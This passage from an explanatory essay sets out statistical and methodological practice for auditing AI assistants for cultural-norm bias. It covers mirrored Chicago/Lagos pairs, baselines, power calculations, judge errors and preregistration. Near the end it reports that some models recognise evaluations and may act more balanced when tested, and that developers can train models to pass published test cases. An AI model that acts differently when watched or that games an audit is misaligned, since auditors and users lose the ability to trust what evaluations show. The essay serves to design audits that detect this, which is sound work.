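Fisher and colleagues' own approximations conflict in this way. Their eight include uniform neutrality and reflective neutrality, in which a system mirrors each user's leanings. On the client call, uniform neutrality requires the same advice for a junior in Chicago and one in Lagos, while reflective neutrality would probably require advice that fits the manners of each junior's office, and an assistant can't do both. The researchers accept such conflicts and recommend choosing an approximation to suit the context.

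Patten answers the objection by arguing that neutrality doesn't have to start from a neutral standpoint. For example, a country might stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to remain friends with Sweden. Its motive is partial, but it can still treat Denmark and Norway equally. Patten supports state neutrality because people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own values. That reason isn't neutral either, and *Neutrality, Political*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes the same point about any neutrality principle based on values. Patten accepts this and concludes that neutrality is a weighty consideration that other values can sometimes override.

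A developer may want its system to treat Lagos and Chicago alike out of principle or because it has customers in both. Whatever the motive, an auditor can test whether the system does.

### How far symmetry can replace a right answer

The mirrored pair partly answers Raz, because it compares a system's answers with each other instead of with a right answer. Two auditors who disagree about how much weight the clients' location deserves can still agree that a system gives it more weight when the clients are in Chicago.

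They do have to agree on what counts as a mirrored case, which is difficult when one norm does more harm than the other. Suppose an auditor tests 100 pairs based on the client call. In 50, the wrong delivery date would cause a minor inconvenience, and in the other 50 it would leave a clinic without medicine. A system follows the facts 90% of the time in the minor cases, whichever city they point to, and always recommends speaking up in the clinic cases.

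| | Facts point to Chicago: Chicago norm wins | Facts point to Lagos: Lagos norm wins | Asymmetry (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor cases | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Clinic cases | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| All cases | 95% | 45% | 50 |

The system favored the Chicago norm only because it prevented a serious harm that the Lagos norm allowed, even though the overall result looks like a severe home default. The auditor can check this explanation by adding 50 pairs in which speaking up is the more harmful choice, perhaps because it would reveal another customer's confidential order. If the system always recommends a private message in those pairs, their asymmetry is −100 points and the total for all 150 pairs falls to zero. If it still recommends speaking up, preventing harm does not explain its earlier recommendations.

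Sometimes the harm is part of the norm, so the auditor can't move it to the other side. If one community lets a widow inherit and the other gives everything to her husband's brothers, the second rule harms her just as much when the communities' names are swapped. An assistant that protected the widow in both versions would have a large asymmetry, while one that followed each community's rule equally often would have an asymmetry of zero.

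Iwasa repeats an example from Alan Montefiore that helps explain why zero may be the wrong target. Two children ask their father to settle a dispute. If he stays out of it or helps both equally, the older and stronger child wins. Raz used the example to show that acting neutrally differs from acting fairly. Patten would also limit neutrality in such cases, because a state has no reason to be neutral toward ways of life that deny other people the opportunity to live by their own values.

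Auditors therefore need a written criterion for removing such cases, such as a violation of a right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, that they apply to both communities. Choosing the criterion is a substantive moral judgment, and critics of neutrality are right that auditors can't avoid it. But auditors can make that judgment openly and report how many cases they removed from each side.

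### Using the developer's own rule

An auditor can also test whether the developer keeps its promises, without deciding what is fair. Patten thinks governments have a general reason to be neutral that doesn't apply to individuals in the same way, and it may not apply to private companies either. But a company that says it treats similar cases alike has accepted a standard, and critics can hold it to that standard without defending a theory of neutrality.

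This tests honesty more than fairness. A developer that openly adopted American manners as its default would pass by applying them everywhere, while one that promised equal treatment and nearly achieved it would fail. Vague promises are also a problem, because a developer that promises to follow "relevant" norms can decide what was relevant after seeing the results. It could choose the clients' location, which sets the baseline at 62%, so that a result of 58% looks harmless. Had the results been different, it could have chosen the senior colleague's location instead.

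The auditor should therefore ask the developer to choose its rule before the test and publish the choice. If the developer declines, the auditor can write down a reasonable interpretation of the developer's promise and give reasons for it.

### Reporting more than one baseline

The other baselines also belong in the report, provided that the auditor chooses them in advance. In the invented audit, the four baselines that predict a share are 45%, 50%, 59% and 62%. If US norms had won 80% of the cases, that share would have been too high by all four baselines, and 30% would have been too low by all four. The baselines disagree only when the result is between 45% and 62%, so Raz's problem affects the direction of the finding only within that range.

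The actual result of 58% falls within the range of the four baselines, so the auditor can't honestly say that the assistant is biased toward the United States without adding "compared with an equal share" or "compared with the two panels' verdicts." Averaging the four baselines to get 54% would not help, because no moral view supports that figure.

Adding an extreme baseline can widen the range of disagreement as far as one likes. A baseline that counts the populations of Chicago and Lagos, for example, would extend the range down to 14%, and almost any result could then be called disputed. Each baseline in the report therefore needs a moral argument that someone is prepared to defend. Few people would defend the population baseline, which implies that bigger cities should set the manners for everyone they do business with.

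The auditor should also name a main baseline. If the developer promises that the system will treat like cases alike, the best choice is usually equal treatment in mirrored pairs, excluding cases where one norm violates a basic right. Community verdicts are a useful second baseline, because a system can treat two cities equally and still give advice that people in both would reject.

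## Sample size, scoring errors and false findings

Even a system that treats Chicago and Lagos alike will rarely have a measured asymmetry of exactly zero. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and the prompts in an audit are only a sample of the questions people ask. Scoring errors can also make a neutral system look biased or hide a real bias, and a system may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use.

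### How many answers an audit needs

Suppose a system applies Chicago manners 60% of the time when the facts point to Chicago, and Lagos manners 50% of the time when they point to Lagos. Its true asymmetry is 10 points. An auditor who tests 100 mirrored pairs, with one answer to each version, has only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (the audit's power). With so few pairs, the measured asymmetry has to reach about 14 points to be significant, so an audit that detected the bias would also overestimate it.

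Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, each group needs this many independent answers:

n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.960 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.842 to the 80% power. For rates of 60% and 50%:

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 385

The auditor therefore needs 385 answers to cases that point to Chicago and another 385 to cases that point to Lagos. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, can do the calculation. Smaller differences require many more answers to detect. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 answers per group, while telling 90% from 60% takes 29.

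### Why ten answers are not ten cases

The 390 answers from running 39 prompts ten times each would not be independent. For example, if the wrong delivery date would leave a clinic without medicine, a model may recommend speaking up all ten times. The repeats make the auditor surer of how the model responds to the clinic case, but they add no information about other cases.

The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures this similarity. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they are always identical. With m runs per prompt, the auditor multiplies the required number of answers by the design effect:

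design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 among them, the design effect is 3.7, so each group needs about 1,420 answers from 142 prompts. The table shows other ways to reach the same power.

| Runs per prompt | Prompts per group | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | 385 |
| 2 | 250 | 500 |
| 5 | 169 | 850 |
| 10 | 142 | 1,420 |
| 50 | 121 | 6,040 |

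The test needs at least about 115 prompts, no matter how many times each one is run. Repeated runs still make sense when good prompts take more work to produce than answers, as they do here, because people from both cities have to check each case.

The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption that a small pilot should test. Jeripity Venkata measured 0.27 among scores for the same dilemma, but those answers came from three models and concerned users in ten countries. One model's repeated answers to the same prompt are probably more alike. If the correlation were 0.7, each group would need about 2,810 answers from 281 prompts.

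Ignoring the correlation between related questions makes a result look more certain than it is. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors, which measure the typical size of chance errors, with and without an adjustment for this correlation. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the adjusted error was three times as large. On a math test that repeated each question in several languages, it was nearly twice as large. An auditor who translates prompts should therefore treat all the translations of a case as one group.

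Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. Because models tend to do badly on the same questions, much of the variation cancels out. Mirrored pairs may not have this advantage. In the clinic case, the danger of staying silent makes the system more likely to follow the facts when the facts point to Chicago and less likely when they point to Lagos. With ten runs per prompt, a correlation of +0.5 between the two versions' rates would reduce the number of pairs needed from 142 to 85, but a correlation of −0.5 would increase it to 200.

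### Resampling whole prompts and models

The bootstrap is a simple way to estimate the uncertainty after the audit. From 142 mirrored pairs, the auditor draws 142 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each drawn pair keeps all its answers to both versions. The auditor calculates the asymmetry for this new set and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval. Drawing individual answers instead would treat ten answers to one prompt as ten independent cases and make the interval too narrow.

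To support a claim about American or Chinese models in general, the auditor has to resample whole models as well as prompts, as Wang and Suresh did. With no system prompt, switching from English to Chinese raised the share of US-built models' answers that assumed Chinese rules by 42.5 points, with an interval from 17 to 65. The interval is wide partly because the four models differed so much. But resampling can't represent untested models, and with three China-built models it can produce only ten different combinations.

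Reducing the randomness of the answers is a poor substitute for more prompts. Users can set a model's temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words. At zero, the model picks the most likely word each time. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it can change the result. Suppose a system follows the facts with 90% probability in every case that points to Chicago and 60% in every case that points to Lagos. If it answers with a single word, setting the temperature to zero raises both rates to 100% and eliminates the 30-point asymmetry.

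### Measuring ordinary inconsistency

An auditor also needs to know how much the answers differ when nothing relevant has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a null test for this, comparing two samples of answers from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and its spread shows how much of a later finding could be noise.

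*Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) used a related check. Seven models received 5,600 pairs of prompts about international conflicts, with the aggressor and the target swapped. A judge scored how unevenly a model treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. Rewording only the opening sentence also produced substantial differences. Swapping the countries added 1.24 points for countries in conflict or political tension and 0.57 for fictional or uncontested ones. Without the rewording test, Abboud and colleagues could have attributed to the countries differences that any small change would cause.

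An audit that finds no significant bias does not rule bias out. An asymmetry of 3 points with an interval from −5 to 11 is consistent with no bias, but also with a bias of 10 points. Kaplan therefore recommends stating how large an effect the test could have missed.

### When the judge shares the default

At ten runs per prompt, the two groups produce about 2,840 answers. Coding that many by hand is slow, so many researchers use another language model as the judge. But a judge trained on text similar to the tested model's may score Chicago manners as ordinary professionalism. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that both AI judges in that audit may have shared the bias it was testing for.

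The table shows how various errors would change the measured asymmetry of two invented systems, neither of which gives compromise answers. The fair system follows the facts 80% of the time in both directions, and the other follows them 90% of the time for Chicago and 60% for Lagos.

| Judge's error | Fair system | System that leans American |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 points | 30 points |
| Mislabels 15% of all answers at random | 0 | 21 |
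| Labels 15% of Lagos answers as Chicago | 15 | 40.5 |
| Labels 15% of Chicago answers as Lagos | −15 | 10.5 |

Random scoring errors make a real bias look smaller, while one-sided errors can make a neutral system look biased or hide most of a real bias. Collecting more answers won't help, because the judge will repeat the error. One-sided errors distort comparisons between systems less. With either one, the measured difference between the two systems is 25.5 points, close to the true difference of 30. Kaplan similarly argues that a judge's constant biases cancel out when it scores a model before and after a change, unless the change is of a kind the judge can't detect.

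*JuICE* (2026) suggests that AI judges miss many cultural errors. Forty-four native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh helped find cultural and language errors in 1,050 AI responses. One response used jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although many Indonesians associate it with funerals. No AI judge found more than 48% of the errors that people had found. Such a judge could easily miss a stereotype of Lagos and credit the system with local knowledge.

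*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how much the choice of AI judge affects scores. On a sample from a safety benchmark, differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the uncertainty in the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 17%. In Messing's tests on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Averaging several judges reduces this uncertainty, but it can't remove an error they all share.

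### Checking the scores

People who know the culture should therefore code at least a random sample of the answers, without knowing which system wrote them. The auditor can also replace "Chicago" and "Lagos" with "City A" and "City B" to keep coders from filling gaps with their own expectations. When Abboud and colleagues hid the country names from their main judge, its scores hardly changed, which is reassuring for their study. But masking can't hide every cue, because an answer that mentions a price in naira, Nigeria's currency, still reveals the place.

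Two coders may agree by chance, especially if one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two coders each label 90% of the answers "Chicago" and 10% "Lagos." They would agree on 82% by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 88%, kappa is only 0.33. Wang and Suresh's two coders, who agreed on 83% of answers spread over more labels, had a kappa of 0.78.

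High agreement between coders doesn't show that they are right. Two people from Chicago might both misread what a discreet chat message means in Lagos. The auditor needs coders from both cities and should report agreement within each city and between the two cities.

A cheaper way to check for scoring errors is to use judge models from different countries. Abboud and colleagues scored every pair with Claude Opus 4.5, an American model, and again with GLM-4.7, a Chinese one. GLM's scores were 1.5 to 2.2 points higher for the countries in conflict or tension, but both judges ranked the models almost identically, and their scores led to the same statistical conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the exact level of bias.

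If an American and a Chinese AI judge agree, it is less likely that either is defaulting to its home country's norms. Both could still default to the norms of the same dominant culture, as Haslett and colleagues' Chinese and American models seemed to. The auditor has to compare the judges with people to detect that. *Jury Duty* (2026) makes this comparison for images, using AI judges associated with different cultures and human raters from matching backgrounds.

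### Questions that create a preference

Survey questions are easier to score than written advice, but their format can change the result. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on a political questionnaire with 62 statements and no neutral option. Without an instruction to choose, every model failed to pick a valid option for at least a quarter of the statements. Minor wording changes, such as asking for a model's "thoughts" instead of its "view," also affected the answers. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 both agreed and disagreed with 23 of the 62 statements. When the models could write freely, their positions changed again.

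Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems with questions about culture. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for an option's number instead of its text, often shifted models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

Khan and colleagues also reexamined a finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. On a scale without a neutral option, the model ranked people from some countries above people from others. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it in every comparison. The forced choice had created at least part of the apparent preference. But a model can learn to give neutral answers and still give unequal advice, so these answers don't prove that it treats everyone alike.

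These models are now old, and instability varies by task. In Messing's 2026 analysis of a multiple-choice knowledge test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Answers seem less stable when a question has no correct answer, judging by the rewording test in *Poli-Bias* and the effect of fact order that Arora and colleagues found.

For the client call, the main test should ask for ordinary written advice, because a forced choice between speaking up and sending a private message would rule out every compromise. The auditor should also write several versions of each prompt, rotate the order of any answer options, and report the range of results.

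### Differences between the test and the product

Most audits send prompts through a developer's API, a connection for software, while most people use an app. The app may give the model the user's location or instructions that the user can't see, and an API may also add hidden instructions. If an app gives the model a user's location in Lagos, an API test without a location may exaggerate how often that user gets American manners. Testing the app can also mislead. If the auditor works in Chicago and the app uses that location, Chicago manners may be a reasonable response, but the auditor could mistake them for a default to the developer's norms.

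Companies also update models without changing their names. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance between helpful and harmful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Jeripity Venkata specified exact model versions for this reason. An audit result applies to one version, so the auditor should repeat a smaller set of cases after each update.

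How much a system reasons before answering can also affect its behavior. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice that included different shares of subtly harmful answers. With reasoning off, the model's behavior worsened steadily as the harmful share rose, but with reasoning on, it resembled that of a model trained on correct advice until the share reached 90%. A system might similarly follow the facts of the client call when it reasons at length but use Chicago manners in a quick reply. The junior employee would probably get the quick reply, so an audit should test both settings.

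Models can also recognize when they are being tested. According to Kaplan, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. A prompt that contrasts Chicago with Lagos and asks whom to obey looks like a test of bias, and a model that recognizes it as one might give more balanced advice than it usually would.

It is less clear how much models change their answers when they recognize a test. Kaplan cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models changed their behavior little when they said they were being tested. In Kaplan's own experiments, the questions that looked most like tests gave no weaker results than the others. But this evidence comes from safety tests, not advice about manners. An auditor can check by comparing the asymmetry on invented pairs with the asymmetry on pairs based on real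 users' questions. If it is 5 points on the invented pairs and 25 on the others, the first figure is a poor guide to ordinary use.

### What access an auditor needs

An outside auditor can run mirrored pairs with an ordinary account. Finding the cause of a bias takes more help from the developer.

| Access | Use in the audit |
|---|---|
| Exact versions that stay available | Repeat the test on the same model |
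| The app, through accounts in both cities | Measure what users actually receive |
| Controls for location, memory and reasoning | Change one setting at a time |
| Hidden instructions | Check whether they specify a place or culture |
| Probabilities of the possible answers | Replace repeated runs when the answer is a single word |
| Base model and later training stages | Find out when a default appears |

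A developer that refuses to share its hidden instructions could still let the auditor run the same prompts with and without them and compare the answers. The auditor should also use some ordinary accounts that the developer can't identify, because the developer could otherwise give the audit accounts a more carefully adjusted system than the public gets.

### Private cases and registered plans

A developer that has seen the test can train its model to pass it. The model might learn to give balanced advice whenever a prompt mentions Chicago and Lagos, yet still favor American manners on a call between Denver and Accra. To detect this, an auditor can write a large set of pairs, publish a random half and keep the rest private. If the asymmetry in the next version is 3 points on the published pairs and 20 on the private ones, the developer has probably trained the model to pass the test more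 than it has reduced the bias. The private pairs pass through the developer's servers during an audit, so the auditor needs an agreement that the developer will not train on them, and should replace them regularly.

Auditors can also mislead by reporting only some of their results. Suppose an auditor compares an unbiased system's treatment of two communities on 20 topics. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 64%. Holm's procedure, one of the corrections in *evalci*, guards against such false findings. It compares the smallest of the 20 p-values with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that isn't below its threshold. But it works only if the auditor counts every comparison, including those left out of the report.

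Researchers have even more room to select results when they choose the judge and prompt. Messing cites a study in which deliberately choosing the AI model and prompt used to label data could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects.

Khan and colleagues recommend registering plans before an experiment. The plan for an audit like this one should specify the number of pairs, the model versions and settings, the codebook, the main baseline, and the rules for excluding cases. Abboud and colleagues completed their plans for the human scoring and the masking test before collecting data for them.

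Publishing the plan before the audit could reveal the test to the developer. The auditor can instead publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Editing the file changes the hash. After the audit, the auditor releases the plan, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. The same method can show that nobody altered the private cases.

Registration must also cover audits that are never published. A developer could commission five independent audits of a system with a real bias and publish only the most flattering one. Even if each audit had 80% power, there would be a 67% chance that at least one missed the bias. The contract should require the auditor to register every audit before it begins and let the auditor publish the results whatever they are.
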